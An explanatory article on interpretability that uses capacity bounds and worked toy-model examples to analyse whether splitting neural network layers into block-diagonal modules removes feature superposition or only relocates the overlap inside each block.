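# Whether block-structured constraints remove superposition or relocate it inside each module

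## Features, superposition and blocks

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. The network computes each activation by multiplying the previous layer's activations by learned weights, adding up the results and usually passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. Some neurons represent one recognizable thing, such as a curve in a picture or a passage of French, which makes them easier to interpret. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

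One proposed remedy for superposition is to divide the network into blocks, groups of neurons with few or no connections to other groups, and interpret each block separately. This might remove the superposition, or features might still overlap within each block.

### Features as directions

On a given input, the activations of a layer with $m$ neurons form a vector, a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". It usually takes the form of a direction in this space: when the property is present, the activations shift along that direction. If several features are active at once, their shifts add up:

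$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, with zero meaning it is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that directions are a network's natural format for features because the vast majority of its computation is linear. Representing each feature as a single direction is an approximation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point to quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

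A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means using more than $m$ directions, so at least some of them are not at right angles. Language models seem to do this on a large scale, since they have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes this point and reports strong superposition in four families of open models. Its analysis treats tokens as the features and looks at the last step of the model, where activations turn into scores for the next token, so it doesn't measure superposition in the intermediate layers.

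### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, and point the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The activations are then $(1, 0)$. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activations with its direction, that is, multiply the matching coordinates and add. For feature 1 this gives 1, which is right. For feature 2 it gives $-0.5$, although feature 2 is absent. That false signal is interference. In general, with directions of length 1, reading feature $i$ gives

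$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

and everything after $f_i$ is interference. Only features at right angles to $w_i$ contribute nothing to it.

In this example, a ReLU, the common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the two readings of $-0.5$ into zeros, so all three features are recovered exactly. This works as long as only one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both on, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are on at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activations are $(0, 0)$, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

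Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide, and so on sparsity, which is how rarely a feature is active. Shi and colleagues work out a still smaller case, two features in a single dimension, where each is independently present with probability $p$. If the network keeps one feature and ignores the other, its average squared error is $p$, because it misses the ignored feature whenever it is present. The network can instead point the two features in opposite directions. With a ReLU, it then errs only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, and it gets both wrong, so the error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

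The same reasoning applies to larger layers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) starts from a layer that stores as many features as it has dimensions, all at right angles, and adds one more that points opposite to an existing feature. When features are rare and independent, the gain is proportional to the probability that a feature is active, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that probability. A layer without overlap is therefore never the best solution in that setting. Dividing a layer into blocks does not make features less rare, so blocks alone are unlikely to remove superposition.

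The benefit of superposition depends on the nonlinearity. In the one-dimensional example, the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues note that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile in their linear model.

The effect of overlap also depends on whether features occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in stretches of Wikipedia text. They found that overlap between words that tend to occur together can help. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and that contribution is usually correct, so a large overlap doesn't always cause a large error. They therefore define a set of features as being in superposition when every feature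 overlaps at least one other and some decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. If no decoder can, the network has lost some of the features rather than storing them all in superposition.

### Overlap and rotation

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. In the triangle above, the first neuron is the first coordinate. It takes the values 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$ for the three features, so it responds to all of them.

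But a neuron can be polysemantic with no overlap anywhere. Take two features in two dimensions and turn them 45 degrees away from the neurons:

$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \quad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. The dot product of the two directions is still zero, so each feature can be read without interference from the other, and rotating the axes back by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to a single feature again, with no loss of information. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this case next to one in which the feature directions do overlap. The two cases look much alike if we examine only the responses of individual neurons.

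This kind of mixing is expected in some parts of a network. The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on the vector's coordinates individually, so, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, training does not favor aligning features with them. Mixing can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which the random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there even though the layer had enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

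A constraint on the network can change how mixed its neurons are without changing how much its features overlap, or the reverse. For example, four features can share two dimensions as two opposite pairs. If the pairs lie along the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to two features. If the pairs are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to all four. The angles between the features are the same in both versions, so the amount of superposition is too, but a score based on individual neurons would be much better for the first. A layer may also gain enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction and still have thoroughly mixed neurons, because the directions don't line up with them. Cleaner neurons in a network with blocks are therefore only weak evidence that its features overlap less.

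### What the zeros do

A block, or module, is a group of neurons (or dimensions) connected only, or almost only, to one another. Designers can impose blocks by fixing the weights between blocks at zero, or by adding a training penalty that makes those weights small. In some architectures, a router also picks which blocks, called experts, run on a given input.

Here is a matrix of weights from four inputs to four neurons, with invented numbers, before and after a division into two blocks:

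$$
\begin{pmatrix}
1.0 & 0.6 & 0.3 & -0.2\\
0.0 & 0.8 & -0.4 & 0.5\\
0.2 & -0.3 & 0.8 & -0.6\\
-0.5 & 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.8
\end{pmatrix}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\begin{pmatrix}
1.0 & 0.6 & 0 & 0\\
0.0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0.8 & -0.6\\
0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.8
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The matrix on the right is called block-diagonal. Each column is the direction along which one input moves the activations. Suppose each input carries exactly one feature. Before the division into blocks, the dot product of columns 1 and 4 is $-0.72$, a heavy overlap. Afterwards it is zero. Columns from different blocks cannot overlap, whatever numbers the blocks contain, because every product in the sum has a zero in it.

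The constraint does not restrict the entries inside a block. Columns 1 and 2 had a dot product of 0.34 before the division and have one of 0.6 after it, because the division removed the entries that partly cancelled their overlap. Columns 3 and 4 end up at right angles, but they are rotated relative to the neuron axes, so neurons 3 and 4 are both polysemantic. A real network would retrain under the constraint and arrive at other numbers, but the zeros outside the blocks would still not determine them.

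Four features in four dimensions don't have to overlap. The harder case is a block whose two inputs already carry three features, arranged as in the triangle. The block's output has only two dimensions, so no choice of its four weights can put three directions at right angles to one another. Scherlis and colleagues express this limit as a formula for a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself.

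### Why people wanted blocks

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, wrote that interpretation "may become much easier" if a network can be decomposed into smaller modules. They placed neurons in space and penalized long connections during training. On a task with two outputs that depended on separate inputs, the network split into two parallel parts, visible in a drawing of the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, and had tested ways to encourage this. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, also aimed for modules that people could study in isolation. They got smaller circuits in an image classifier (a circuit is the part of a network that does a given task), but concluded that the expected benefits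 for interpretation had not appeared.

There is other evidence that weights can become sparser and more modular without the computation becoming easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a March 2026 study, removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights. It reports that a measure of the weights' modularity doubled, from 0.27 to 0.54, but the circuits took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, still lists modularity among the constraints that might make future models transparent by design.

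### Four fates of an overlapping feature

Take a feature that overlapped others in the unconstrained network. Once blocks are in place and training is over, it can end up in one of four ways:

1. It has a dimension to itself.
2. It overlaps other features inside its block.
3. Its overlap has moved to a part of the network that the constraint doesn't touch.
4. The network no longer represents it.

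Elhage and colleagues found that a feature in their small models could get its own dimension, overlap with other features, or not be represented at all. Real constraints usually cover some weight matrices and leave others free, so a fourth possible outcome is that the feature moves to another part of the network. Outcomes can differ between features, so a single network may show all four.

A block constraint counts as removing a feature from superposition only if the feature gets its own dimension and the network keeps the same features and the same total number of dimensions. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) shows why the total must stay the same. Its method spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons, and interference falls, but the extra neurons could explain the improvement even if the pattern of zeros contributed nothing. When the number of dimensions is fixed and there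 are more features than dimensions, the features can't all have their own, with or without blocks.

If the constraints remove superposition, researchers can study a module alone and trust what they find, because no feature in it interferes with reading another. Researchers still have to separate the features if they overlap inside a block, which requires a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. However, they have fewer possible sources of false signals to search through, because in that layer these can only come from features in the same block.

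Overlap that has moved outside the module is more misleading. The module itself may look clean while the features get mixed before they reach it or after they leave it, for example in the residual stream, and this can't be detected by inspecting the module alone. Dropping a feature also makes the module easier to read, but only because there is less in it. This raises the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, though for a rare feature the rise may be small enough to miss.

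## A linear layer split into blocks: the capacity calculation

If a single linear layer's features are known, we can calculate how splitting the layer into blocks affects their overlap using only arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic comes from Scherlis and colleagues, who treat a layer's dimensions as a limited capacity to divide among its features. They did not study blocks that a designer imposes, so the worked examples below are new calculations from published equations.

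### How much of a dimension a feature has

Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. If $w_i$ is at right angles to every other direction, only its own term is nonzero and the capacity is 1. Any overlap increases the denominator, which lowers the capacity. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a direction of length zero, and its capacity is set to 0.

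When three features form a triangle in two dimensions, with a dot product of $-0.5$ between every pair, each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Capacity depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change it and can't be mistaken for superposition.

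$C_i$ is also the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its reading, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each is read by taking a dot product with its direction. In the triangle, the reading of feature 1 is $f_1 - 0.5 f_2 - 0.5 f_3$, and $f_1$ accounts for two thirds of its variance. A nonlinear readout can be more accurate. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes the geometry of the directions, and doesn't by itself determine how accurately a decoder recovers a feature or whether the network uses it.

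The central result is that the capacities in a layer with $D$ dimensions add up to at most $D$:

$$\sum_i C_i \le D$$

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Collect the directions into one $D \times D$ matrix, $F = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $w_i^\top F w_i$. Now define a second number for each feature, its leverage $\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$, where $F^{+}$ is the inverse of $F$ (or the pseudoinverse, the nearest substitute, if $F$ has no inverse). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

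$$(w_i \cdot w_i)^2 \le (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{+} w_i)$$

Dividing both sides by $w_i^\top F w_i$ gives $C_i \le \ell_i$. The leverages sum to the trace of $F^{+}F$, which equals the number of dimensions the directions span. That number is the rank of the weight matrix, which can't exceed $D$.

So if a layer represents $r$ features and $r$ is larger than $D$, the features must together fall short of full capacity by at least $r - D$. The bound limits total capacity, not the number of features. A layer can hold far more than $D$ directions if small overlaps are tolerable, but at most $D$ of them can have a dimension to themselves.

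Trained toy models come close to the limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 copies of the small ReLU model from Elhage and colleagues, using 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and many levels of sparsity. Across these settings, the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions. Constraining the weights of these models would therefore recover almost no unused capacity.

### Applying the bound to each block

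Suppose the layer is block-diagonal and each feature enters only one block. Features in different blocks then contribute nothing to one another's denominators, so each block is a small layer in its own right and obeys its own bound. In a block $b$ with $d_b$ dimensions and $r_b$ represented features,

$$\sum_{i \in b} C_i \le d_b$$

If $r_b$ exceeds $d_b$, some features in the block must overlap. The feature excess, $\max(0,\, r_b - d_b)$, is the smallest possible total shortfall in capacity across the block's features. The number of overlapping features can be larger, since a block with one feature too many can fit two features into a single dimension or spread the shortfall over all of them.

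For the whole layer, add up the excesses. Each term $\max(0,\, r_b - d_b)$ is at least $r_b - d_b$ and at least zero, so

$$\sum_b \max(0,\, r_b - d_b) \;\ge\; \max(0,\, r - D)$$

The right-hand side is the excess of the same layer without blocks. So if the features and the total number of dimensions are fixed, splitting the layer can't lower the minimum shortage of capacity. The two sides are equal unless one block has spare dimensions while another has too many features. In that case, the crowded block can't use the spare dimensions.

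Without blocks, a layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions has an excess of 80. If the layer is divided into four blocks of five dimensions and each block receives 25 features, each has an excess of 20, and the total is still 80. If the blocks instead receive 2, 38, 30 and 30 features, the excesses are 0, 33, 25 and 25, or 83 in total. The total is higher because three of the first block's dimensions are unused, so the directions in the proof span 17 dimensions instead of 20.

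Features that several blocks need take up more capacity. Suppose ten of the 100 features are needed in all four blocks, as might happen with a broad feature like the language of a text. No block has access to another's activations, so each needs its own copy. The blocks together then hold $90 + 4 \times 10 = 130$ representations in 20 dimensions. The excess is 110 if every block holds at least five representations. The extra copies are needed because the blocks are isolated. The number of distinct features has not changed, and a readout with access to all 20 dimensions could combine the copies.

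A designer could avoid the copies by letting every block read some common dimensions. For example, four common dimensions could hold the ten shared features, and four private blocks of four dimensions each could hold the other 90. The excess is then $6 + 74 = 80$ again. But this loosens the constraint, and the ten shared features now overlap in a space that doesn't belong to any module.

### The same total, from fewer features

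Feature excess can miss some of the damage from an uneven split. A second measure, the total squared overlap, picks it up. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $D$ dimensions, with $N$ at least $D$,

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N(N-D)}{D}$$

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves this in a few lines. The eigenvalues of $F$, which measure how much of the directions' squared length lies along each of its principal axes, sum to $N$. Their squares sum to at least $N^2/D$, with equality when all the eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the $N$ dot products of directions with themselves leaves the bound.

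Applied block by block to the 100 features, the formula gives:

| Features in each block | Feature excess | Least total squared overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| No blocks | 80 | 400 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 80 | 400 |
| 15, 35, 25, 25 | 80 | 440 |
| 2, 38, 30, 30 | 83 | 551 |
| 32, 32, 33, 33 (ten features copied into all four) | 110 | 715 |

The third row shows how the measures differ. Every block uses all its capacity, so the excess stays at 80. The total squared overlap still rises, because it increases more in the second block than it decreases in the first. It returns to 400 only when every block has the same number of features per dimension.

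Even the balanced split concentrates interference in fewer, stronger overlaps. Without blocks, each feature can overlap 99 others, and the minimum typical overlap (the root mean square of the dot products) is 0.20. In a balanced block, each feature can overlap only 24 others, but the minimum typical overlap is about twice as large, at 0.41. At these minimums, the squared overlaps on an average feature add up to 4 in both cases.

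These are minimums, and a real network might have more overlap. If it does, a constraint could in principle reduce the overlap without dropping a feature or adding a dimension. For 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, Borobia and colleagues compared the interference left by the best linear readout with the minimum for a matrix of that shape. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while the released matrices were all between 0.6% and 20% above it.

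The gap seems to come from what the models had learned. Autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialized copy of a model were within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers tested. If the dictionaries describe the models' features correctly, any rearrangement could remove at most about a sixth of the interference, and there is no particular reason to expect block constraints to remove that much.

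### What training does with a balanced split

The bounds take the set of represented features as given, but training determines that set, and a split might change it. Scherlis and colleagues also analyze a small, simple model that shows when this happens.

The model's inputs are $N$ independent features $x_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Its task is to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, a weighted sum of their squares, where the weight $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has $D$ neurons. Each forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant. With the best constant, the average squared error is

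$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

Here $n_i = w_i \cdot w_i$ is the squared length of feature $i$'s direction. The first sum penalizes feature directions that have the wrong length. The second penalizes interference, which in this model consists of products $x_i x_j$ that appear in the output but not in the target.

The constant $k$ is the kurtosis of the features, the average of $x_i^4$ when the variance is 1. It measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability $p$, uniformly distributed over a range centered at zero when active, and zero otherwise, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, so rarer features have higher kurtosis. A kurtosis of 13, used in most examples below, corresponds to a feature that is active about 14% of the time.

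It helps to rewrite the loss in terms of capacity. By the definition of $C_i$, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to $n_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$, so

$$L = \sum_i \left[(k-1)(n_i - v_i)^2 + 2 n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\right)\right]$$

The loss now depends only on each feature's length and capacity. It doesn't matter which features a given feature overlaps.

Suppose all features have importance 1 and the kurtosis is above 3. The best solution then gives every feature the same capacity, $D/N$. A balanced split can do this too, because each block has the same ratio of dimensions to features as the whole layer, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that directions with those capacities exist. The lengths can also stay the same, so an optimally trained network has the same loss after the split, and each feature still gets only $D/N$ of a dimension.

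Six features and three neurons make this concrete. With $k = 13$, every feature has capacity $1/2$ and the loss is 10.29. Now divide the layer into three blocks of one neuron and two features each. Both features in a block must lie along the same line, so the squared dot product between them is $n^2$, where $n$ is their common squared length. The loss of one block is

$$12 \times 2(n-1)^2 + 4n^2$$

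This is smallest at $n = 6/7$, where it equals 3.43. Three blocks give 10.29, the same as before.

An interpretability researcher might hope for one feature per neuron instead, with each block keeping one of its features at full length and dropping the other. There is then no interference, but each dropped feature adds $k - 1 = 12$ to the loss, for a total of 36. Training that minimizes the loss will not arrive at this solution, even though the blocks are as small as possible.

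The same comparison works for any kurtosis. If two features share a neuron, the best loss for the block is

$$\frac{4(k-1)}{k+1}$$

Keeping one and dropping the other gives a loss of $k-1$. Sharing gives a lower loss when $4/(k+1) < 1$, which means $k > 3$. At $k = 3$ the two losses are equal. Below 3, the loss is lowest when the network drops three of the six features, with or without blocks.

An uneven split does raise the loss. With $k = 13$ and equal importance, the loss for the 100 features in 20 dimensions is 480, both without blocks and with four blocks of 25 features each. When the four blocks hold 2, 38, 30 and 30 features, the best loss is 566, which is 18% higher. The two features in the first block no longer overlap, so analyzing that block alone would make the constraint look successful.

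### Diminishing returns

Why does a kurtosis of 3 make the difference? Consider how much a feature gains from each extra piece of a dimension. With the best choice of length, a feature of importance 1 and capacity $C$ contributes

$$\frac{2(k-1)(1-C)}{2 + (k-3)C}$$

to the loss. At $k = 13$, a feature with no capacity costs 12. The first half of a dimension brings this down to 1.7, and the second half removes only the remaining 1.7. Returns diminish steeply, so it is better to give two features half a dimension each than to give one of them the whole.

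At $k = 2$ the pattern reverses. The first half of a dimension lowers the loss from 1 to 0.67, and the second half lowers it from 0.67 to 0, so it is better to give one feature a full dimension than to split the dimension between two. At $k = 3$ the returns are constant.

Scherlis and colleagues treat this as an ordinary resource allocation problem. At the best allocation, a small increase in capacity must lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. Otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. They expect the general principle to hold beyond their model, although the exact relationship between capacity and loss will differ.

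A block constraint limits where capacity can go without changing these returns, which depend on the features' kurtosis and importance. The network can still move capacity between features within a block until their returns are equal, but it can't move capacity between blocks, however large the difference in returns. This restriction matters only when the blocks aren't well matched, in which case the network may end up with a different set of overlapping features.

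### How a split can create superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and four features with importances 10, 10, 1 and 1, and the kurtosis is 13. Without blocks, the best solution gives each important feature its own dimension and drops the other two, so there is no superposition. The loss is $12 \times (1^2 + 1^2) = 24$.

The layer can be divided into two blocks of one neuron each, with the two important features in one block and the two unimportant ones in the other. The important features then have only one dimension between them, and the loss is lowest, at 343, when they share it. The two unimportant features share the other neuron, at a loss of 3.4. The total is 346, more than fourteen times the original loss, and both blocks contain overlap.

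Extra capacity would be a hundred times as valuable in the first block as in the second, because the gain grows with the square of importance, but the constraint prevents the network from moving capacity between blocks. Without the constraint, the network would take capacity away from the unimportant features until it no longer represented them.

Pairing each important feature with an unimportant one avoids this. Within such a block, a feature of importance 1 is worth representing only if its partner's importance is below 6. The partner's importance is 10, so the neuron represents only the stronger feature. The loss is 24 with no overlap, the same as without blocks. The two splits have the same block size and the same number of features available to each block, and differ only in how the features are grouped.

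In a similar example with importances 100, 10, 10 and 1, splitting the layer into blocks removes superposition instead. Without blocks, the most important feature gets one dimension, the two middle features share the other, and the last is dropped, for a loss of 355. If the blocks pair 100 with 10 and 10 with 1, the weaker feature in each block isn't worth representing, so each neuron represents exactly one feature. But the network also stops representing one of the middle features, and the loss rises to 1,212.

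Someone who looked only at the neurons would conclude that the constraint failed in the first example and succeeded in the second. Neither example contradicts the inequality for feature excess, which compares networks that represent the same features. The number of represented features rises from two to four in the first example and falls from three to two in the second. A measurement of overlap therefore needs to be accompanied by a count of features, and preferably by a comparison of the loss.

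### Other models and other losses

The quadratic model is unusual in that its loss depends only on lengths and capacities, so it might exaggerate how little a balanced split matters. A different calculation, for the more common ReLU model, gives the same answer when the blocks are large. *Emergent phases of superposition* derives an approximate loss for a wide layer that represents all of its features:

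$$L \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 E^2}{mn}\,\log\frac{n}{E}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $m$ the number of dimensions, $E$ the average number of features active at once, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their strengths. The loss is an average over features. If the layer is divided into ten matching blocks, $n$, $m$ and $E$ are each ten times smaller within a block, but these factors cancel, so the loss stays the same.

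The formula assumes that many features are active in each block. The study's experiments mostly used 10,000 features with about 50 active at a time, so splitting the layer into ten blocks would leave about five active in each. With much smaller blocks, the approximation becomes doubtful, and the formula could overestimate or underestimate the disadvantage of splitting.

It also predicts that uneven splits increase the loss here. If one of two equally wide blocks holds 80% of the features, and both blocks are still wide enough to represent all of their features, the predicted loss rises by 36%. But the crowded block may be too narrow. Below a critical width, which grows in proportion to $E\log(n/E)$, the model drops some features entirely and lets the rest overlap. The crowded block has half of the layer's dimensions but needs 80% of the whole layer's critical width. A layer up to 1.6 times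 its critical width could therefore represent every feature without blocks but drop some with them.

The kurtosis threshold is less likely to carry over. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature was active 2% of the time, which gives it a kurtosis of 90. In the quadratic model, features that rare would certainly share dimensions. But networks trained on the usual squared error computed the ReLU of half the features perfectly and ignored the rest.

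The networks began to share neurons when the researchers changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight. The networks then handled all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had a similar effect. The loss also mattered in the small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained, where interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the minimum after training on squared error, but within 0.02% of the minimum after training on the fourth power.

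So rarity doesn't always lead to superposition. When a network computes something new from its features, the choice of loss can determine whether it shares neurons or drops features. Blocks might also do more harm in such a network. The shared solution works because each feature has its own combination of neurons, with little overlap between combinations. There are over two million ways to choose five neurons from fifty, but only one way to choose five from a block of five. A network divided into ten such blocks would need a different solution, and it's unclear how good that would be.

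### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that features are independent, but real features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues gave small ReLU networks twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks also arranged the feature directions in a circle, so that correlated features helped reconstruct one another. With between six and ten dimensions, they arranged the directions in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. Dividing the twelve features among blocks would break up the circle, so correlated features would help reconstruct one another less. Features that almost never occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm to reconstruction, so a block that groups them may have a lot of overlap but hardly any interference in practice. The choice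 of which features share a block can therefore matter as much as the number of features in it.

The calculation also assumes a fixed assignment of features to blocks. This is realistic when the inputs are already divided, for example when each block receives only the output of the same block in the previous layer. If the assignment is learned instead, training can avoid the worst cases. Features with importances of 10, 10, 1 and 1 can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the two that put a 10 with a 1 in each block reach the unconstrained optimum. Gradient descent may still settle on the third, because it sets the groups while the features are still forming.

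The inequality still holds in a trained language model, but it's hard to put numbers into it because the features aren't known. We can't read $r_b$ off the weights, and an estimate from a sparse autoencoder depends partly on the width chosen for the autoencoder.

This calculation covers one layer with a fixed number of dimensions. If a design adds dimensions, as some routed networks do, $D$ changes. The bound also applies separately to every other place that stores the features, including the residual stream.

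## Toy autoencoders that form blocks without being told to

Small networks often develop block structure during training even when their weights are unconstrained. The best-known examples are the autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. Their features separate into groups at right angles to one another, and features within each group are still in superposition.

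### The experiment

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into $m$ activations and reconstructs it with the same weights:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a vector of learned biases. The loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance. Because the researchers invent the features, they can read every direction off the weights.

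In one experiment, a network has five dimensions for 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When all the features are always active, the network gives each of the five most important its own dimension and drops the other fifteen. As the features become sparser, it represents more of them. At first only the less important features share dimensions, in pairs that point in opposite directions, while the most important keep their own. At high sparsity, all the features share dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network represents only the top five at every sparsity level.

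To see how abrupt these changes are, the researchers reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often both were active from always to 1% of the time. The three obvious arrangements are to drop the first feature, drop the second, or point them in opposite directions. The calculated losses of these arrangements cross, so the best one changes suddenly, like a phase change in physics. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found that some of the changes are gradual. He also found that when both features are important and often active, their directions can end up nearly the same, so the network represents something like their sum.

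### Groups at right angles

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature doesn't fall smoothly as sparsity rises. It stays near one half over a wide range, where the network stores about 60 features as 30 opposite pairs. The capacities of individual features cluster at a few other fractions too, each of which corresponds to a regular shape. If all directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products, including the one with itself:

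| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dot products with the others | Capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 twice | 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 three times | 1/(1 + 0.33) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |

These shapes lie in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, five points that repel each other on a sphere form a triangle around the equator and a pair at the poles. If five features shared three dimensions evenly, each would have a capacity of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead found capacities of 2/3 and 1/2, which are the values for a separate triangle and pair.

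Ivanov and colleagues use the same arrangement as an example, with "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in the triangle and "heads" and "tails" in the pair. The dot products between all five directions are

$$
W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}
1 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 0 & 0\\
-0.5 & 1 & -0.5 & 0 & 0\\
-0.5 & -0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\
0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

This matrix is block-diagonal, and all five features are in superposition. The blocks are visible only because the features in each group are listed together. If we list them as rock, heads, paper, tails, scissors, the same zeros are scattered across the matrix. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look at $WW^\top$, which doesn't depend on the order. Its eigenvalue is 1.5 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis of the pair. Dividing a feature's squared length by the eigenvalue for its group gives its capacity, which is 2/3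 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair.

The ReLU probably explains much of why separate groups form. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings of features at obtuse angles to it, so only features at acute angles produce false signals. At most $2m$ directions fit into $m$ dimensions with no acute angles between them, and any $m + k$ such directions must fall into at least $k$ groups at right angles to one another. For example, 60 such directions in 30 dimensions must form 30 opposite pairs.

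A pentagon packs five features into two dimensions, one more than this limit allows, so neighboring feature vectors have to form acute angles. The network learns slightly negative biases, which cancel small false signals, and makes the vectors a little longer to compensate for the biases.

Elhage and colleagues called some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model. Two of them later noted that the shapes tend to be cleaner when more features share the space and when training is longer.

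### What full capacity requires

Scherlis and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't depend on the ReLU. A layer reaches the limit on its total capacity exactly when its weight matrix has the form

$$W = QBP$$

Here $P$ puts the features in some order, $B$ is block-diagonal, and $Q$ rotates the result. Within each block of $B$, the directions must be balanced, meaning their total squared length is the same along every axis of the block's subspace. So in any layer that uses its full capacity, features interfere only with others in their own group.

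The theorem allows a single group that contains every feature, and group size depends on the model. The ReLU autoencoder forms many small groups, while the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues puts all its overlapping features into one large group.

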